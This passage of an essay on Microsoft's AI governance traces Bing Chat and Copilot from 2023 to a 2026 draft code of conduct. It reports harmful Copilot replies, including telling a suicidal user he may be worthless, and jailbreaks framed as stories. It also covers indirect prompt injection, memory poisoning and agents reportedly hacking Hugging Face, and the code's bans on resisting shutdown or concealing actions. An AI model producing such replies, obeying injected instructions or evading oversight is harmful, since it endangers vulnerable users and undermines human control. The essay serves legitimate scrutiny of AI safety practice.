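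The 400 people reported in 2024 seems to be the last total Microsoft has published. Its 2025 transparency report describes the responsible AI community by role, from vice presidents down to champions, but gives no new headcount. The corresponding part of the 2026 report mentions more investment in staff who build custom AI for customers and an updated whistleblower policy that covers concerns about AI, but again gives no total.

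Microsoft has continued to cut staff. It laid off thousands of people in July 2025, which Fortune (2025) called its largest round in more than two years, and another 4,800 in July 2026 (ABC News' *Microsoft is laying off 4,800 workers* (2026)). In October 2026 it offered voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees, 27% of its workforce, according to Collins's *Microsoft offers 60,000 workers voluntary redundancy buyout option* (2026). The eligible divisions included Windows and Copilot but not cybersecurity, according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Reportedly Offers Buyouts to 60,000 Employees in Latest Cuts, Guardian Reports* (2026), which summarized a Guardian article citing Bloomberg.

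None of this coverage gives a figure for responsible AI staff. Many of them now work inside product divisions, so some could leave Copilot or Windows along with others who take the offer. Reporters would find those departures harder to notice than the closure of the Ethics and Society team in 2023.

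## How Microsoft governed Bing Chat and Copilot

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and Bass covered the launch for Bloomberg. The new Bing could summarize search results, write poems and letters, and answer follow-up questions in a chat window. It ran partly on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI did not release to the public until March. Within days, the chatbot turned hostile or far too personal in long conversations with some users.

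*The new Bing* (2023), a Microsoft paper last updated in April, describes the company's precautions for Bing Chat. Because the update came after the chatbot's problems had emerged, the paper mixes safeguards that existed at launch with fixes made later. Microsoft said it had followed the Responsible AI Standard and worked with the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether Committee. It didn't say who approved the launch or whether anyone at the Office had objected.

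### The safeguards

Microsoft began examining GPT-4 in late summer 2022, about six months before the launch. Its testers joined OpenAI's in red teaming the model without added safeguards to learn its capabilities and limits and how people might misuse it. Later, a team from several disciplines ran many rounds of red teaming on Bing itself, while other testers looked for faults without simulating attacks. Both stages were necessary. Good filters can make an unsafe model safe to use, but a product can also create dangers the model did not have, for example by feeding it text from web pages.

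Red teaming can show that a chatbot will give a certain kind of harmful answer, but not how often. To measure that, Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations likely to produce harmful answers. A second AI system used the templates to chat with Bing as a simulated user. GPT-4 then labeled the conversations as harmful or not, using guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists follow. Microsoft revised the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely matched people's, then used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content. Microsoft could repeat the test whenever it changed the product.

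This is a sensible way to check far more conversations than people could read. But it covers only the kinds of conversation that someone wrote a template for, and GPT-4 was in effect grading its own output. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says its researchers have since found "significant validity gaps" in tests where one AI system assesses another, and in common red teaming metrics. The Bing paper doesn't give the scores or the level of agreement between GPT-4 and the human labelers.

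Other safeguards worked while people were using Bing. For each message, the system sent the model the message, the recent conversation, the top search results and standing instructions called the metaprompt. The search results helped keep answers close to published sources, and links let users check the answers. Microsoft admitted that the model could still add claims the sources didn't contain, especially calculations, financial figures, dates and prices. Separate programs called classifiers scanned the user's message and the model's reply for problems such as violence or self-harm. If a classifier flagged something, Bing could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results.

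Finally, Microsoft released Bing in stages. People joined a waitlist and signed in with a Microsoft account, which made it easier to act against abuse. Children's accounts could not sign up. The company changed the product daily as it learned how people used it. A waitlist limits how many people a fault can reach, but it also means the first users are testing the product.

### "Sydney" and the limit on long conversations

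Those users soon got long, odd and highly personal replies from Bing, which called itself "Sydney", an early code name for the product. Davalos and Bass (2024) recalled this a year later in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*. In the best-known exchange, Bing told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and having Bing refuse certain questions. On February 17 it set the limit at five turns, each a user's message and a reply.

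In the April paper, Microsoft called the problem "conversational drift" and said very long sessions could produce replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone." That description was mild, given that Bing had offered unrequested marital advice.

The limit made sense because Bing added each reply to the conversation it sent back to the model, so one strange answer could lead to a stranger one. Starting a new session cleared that history. But the limit didn't change the model's tendencies, and it also cut short useful conversations, which is probably why Microsoft was still considering other remedies in April.

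Microsoft does not seem to have explained why months of testing failed to prevent this. The measurements it named in the paper covered harmful content, claims without a source, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. A declaration of love isn't obviously any of these. Microsoft also wrote that it had learned about long sessions "during the preview period", which suggests that its testers had held few of them or had not thought the results serious. The staged release helped in one respect, because Microsoft found and limited the fault before opening Bing to everyone. Still, it would have been better to learn before the preview that people like to talk to a chatbot for two hours.

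### The Copilot replies of February 2024

On February 28, 2024, Davalos and Bass reported that Microsoft was investigating another set of disturbing replies from the chatbot, which it had by then renamed Copilot. One user, who claimed to have PTSD, had asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologized, and then used emojis three more times. It told the user, "I don't care if you live or die." In another exchange, it accused someone of lying and asked them not to contact it again.

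Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". It first told him he had a lot to live for. Then it said that perhaps he didn't, that he might not be "a valuable or worthy person", and added a devil emoji. In the longer extract that Quartz published, Copilot then said that it could be caring or uncaring and that "you can't tell if I'm being honest or not."

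A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg that the behavior was limited to a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people would not encounter it when using the service as intended. The company said it had strengthened its filters to help detect and block such prompts. But Fraser said there wasn't "anything particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had done.

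The published extracts aren't enough to settle this dispute, partly because earlier messages in a conversation affect later replies. The request about emojis looks like a test, and the person who made it did not immediately respond to the reporters. A data scientist might also probe a chatbot out of curiosity and not consider it a trick. Davalos and Bass didn't say who was right. They put Fraser's denial directly after Microsoft's statement and described his question, so readers could judge how devious it was.

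Even if Microsoft was right about every user, it in effect admitted that people could get past its safeguards by typing ordinary English. A misleading prompt may explain why the model wrote a cruel reply, but not why the reply reached the user. In 2023 Microsoft had said that Bing's classifiers checked replies as well as prompts, and that self-harm was one of the problems they addressed. If Copilot still worked that way, a filter should have caught the second half of the answer to Fraser, whatever his motives. Such filters are hard to tune, since a crude one would also have blocked the supportive first half, but that difficulty has little to do with the user's intentions.

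The phrase "as intended" is also weak because the impact assessments required by the Standard are supposed to cover foreseeable uses. Someone in a crisis may not be using a general-purpose assistant as its designers intended, but that person's question is easy to foresee. Microsoft also gave no figure for its "small number of prompts", so nobody outside the company could tell how rare the replies were.

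The article also explained why the problem went beyond rude chatbots. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine learning systems, said a chatbot that refused a dangerous request might comply if the user disguised it as a scene in a story. Researchers had shown in 2023 that similar techniques could enable fraud and phishing. Microsoft was meanwhile adding Copilot to Windows, Office and its security software, where a successful attack could do more harm than an unpleasant message.

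### Nadella's objection to humanlike AI

In May 2024, three months after the Copilot story, Satya Nadella told Bass and Emily Chang of Bloomberg that people should not treat AI as human and that he preferred to think of it as a tool.

Sydney is good evidence for his view, because its declarations unsettled people by sounding like a person's. Copilot supports the view less clearly. It told the user with PTSD that it did not care, and in the same reply described itself as "an AI companion" without emotions like the user's. That description was accurate, but it did not make the reply any less cruel. Microsoft's product design also conflicted with its chief executive's advice, because a chatbot that speaks in the first person, uses emojis and calls itself a companion encourages people to treat it as human.

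Microsoft has since addressed this in the Standard's Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its 2026 transparency report lists the measures for consumer products, including classifiers, prepared responses to suicidal thoughts, age-based access controls and parental controls. Microsoft has good reason to expect personal questions, since health is the most common topic among people using Copilot on their phones, and nearly one in five health conversations involve someone assessing their own symptoms.

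### Testing and release review in 2026

Microsoft has greatly expanded its testing since Bing Chat. Its central AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and Microsoft says its testing grew 1.5 times in a year. The company also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Under agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, government-backed experts try to misuse Microsoft's systems or get around their safeguards. These outside testers have less reason than Microsoft's staff to be lenient, but Microsoft decides how much of their findings to include in its report.

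Microsoft has automated more of its pre-release reviews and now uses the answers to a few factual questions about a product to determine which requirements apply. It could hardly handle nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, or about ten every working day, without something like this. But a wrong answer could subject a risky product to less demanding requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality control to catch such errors, but doesn't say how many it finds.

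Microsoft's central red team ran about one operation for every 25 reviews. The ratio is approximate because the two counts cover different twelve-month periods and one operation might cover several products. Still, most new AI features probably reach customers without being tested by the central red team, which concentrates on new and high-impact technology while product teams test their own work.

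Agents accounted for 30% of the generative AI releases that Microsoft assessed. They make the old problem of manipulated prompts worse because they can act on what they read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent may follow them when a user asks for something harmless, such as a summary. Microsoft's 2024 explanation would not apply to such an attack, because the user would have done nothing wrong.

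One of Microsoft's defenses, called spotlighting, helps the model distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content. Microsoft also restricts what an agent may do, so that a successful attack causes less damage. Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks for office workers, must get the user's explicit approval before it takes a sensitive action. Browse with Copilot, which operates a web browser, shows its actions as they happen and lets the user interrupt.

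Permissions and approvals seem more dependable than the other defenses, because they can work even when the model fails to detect an attack. But approvals depend on people reading what they approve, and someone who sees thirty requests a day may stop reading them. Microsoft has also trained its engineers to look for faults that a single conversation with a chatbot would not reveal, such as "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information that the system stores and uses later. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on identifying threats to agents.

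### The Humanist AI Code of Conduct

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets rules for how its own models should behave. The code comes from Microsoft AI, the division run by Mustafa Suleyman that develops the company's in-house MAI models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Reuters reported that the division spent five to six months on it and consulted outside experts (*Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

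Suleyman told Reuters that the discussion of AI safety was urgent, and called the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents that July "a warning shot". Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were also calling for slower AI development at the time. But the code's main idea was older than the attack, since Microsoft AI had already said in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it wanted very capable systems that concentrated on particular problems and had limited autonomy.

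The draft has some absolute prohibitions that neither customers nor users can override. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), models must not assist with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or make malicious deepfakes. They must not resist correction or shutdown by authorized people, conceal what they are doing, or expand their own goals. Any AI system they delegate work to must follow safety limits at least as strict. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) adds violent and sexually explicit content to the list. Some of these rules will have drawbacks. A strict ban on attack code, for example, would make the models less useful to security researchers, who often write such code to prove that a flaw is real.

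When instructions conflict, Microsoft's AI code of conduct comes first, then the policies of the business using the model, then the user's preferences. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that text from web pages, files and other AI systems has no authority by default. The model should therefore treat a hidden command in a document as something it has read, not as an order. A model must also fail at a task if it could succeed only by meaningfully violating the code. This rule addresses the concern that an AI system might do something dangerous to finish its work.

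Microsoft takes a firmer position on the moral status of AI than Anthropic, which describes itself as "deeply uncertain" about that of its Claude models. According to BNN Bloomberg, Microsoft's draft code states that the company's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Nadella's 2024 remarks were about how people should think of AI, but the draft makes a similar view a rule for training it.

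The code is narrower than its title suggests. It covers MAI models even when other companies use them, but not models from other developers that Microsoft uses or hosts, as Hennis points out. It would not have applied to the GPT-4 model behind Bing Chat. In GitHub Copilot, it would cover the MAI model Microsoft has built into the product but not the product as a whole, so whether it applies depends on which model a customer is using.

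Microsoft does not seem to have described any role for the Office of Responsible AI in writing the code. Hennis reports that the draft does not replace internal safety, legal or governance processes, which presumably include the Office's reviews. The Office's Standard sets out what employees must do before a release, while the code describes how a model should behave. MAI models will probably have to satisfy both, since Microsoft already cites them in its transparency report as examples of how it applies the Standard.

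The six-week public comment period would have ended around October 26. The questions Suleyman left open included whether AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. Both are close to what went wrong when Copilot kept sending emojis to a user who had asked it to stop. Microsoft said in September that it was not yet training models on the draft, according to Woollacott. It planned to publish a revised version toward the end of the year and use it to guide model development from 2027. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.
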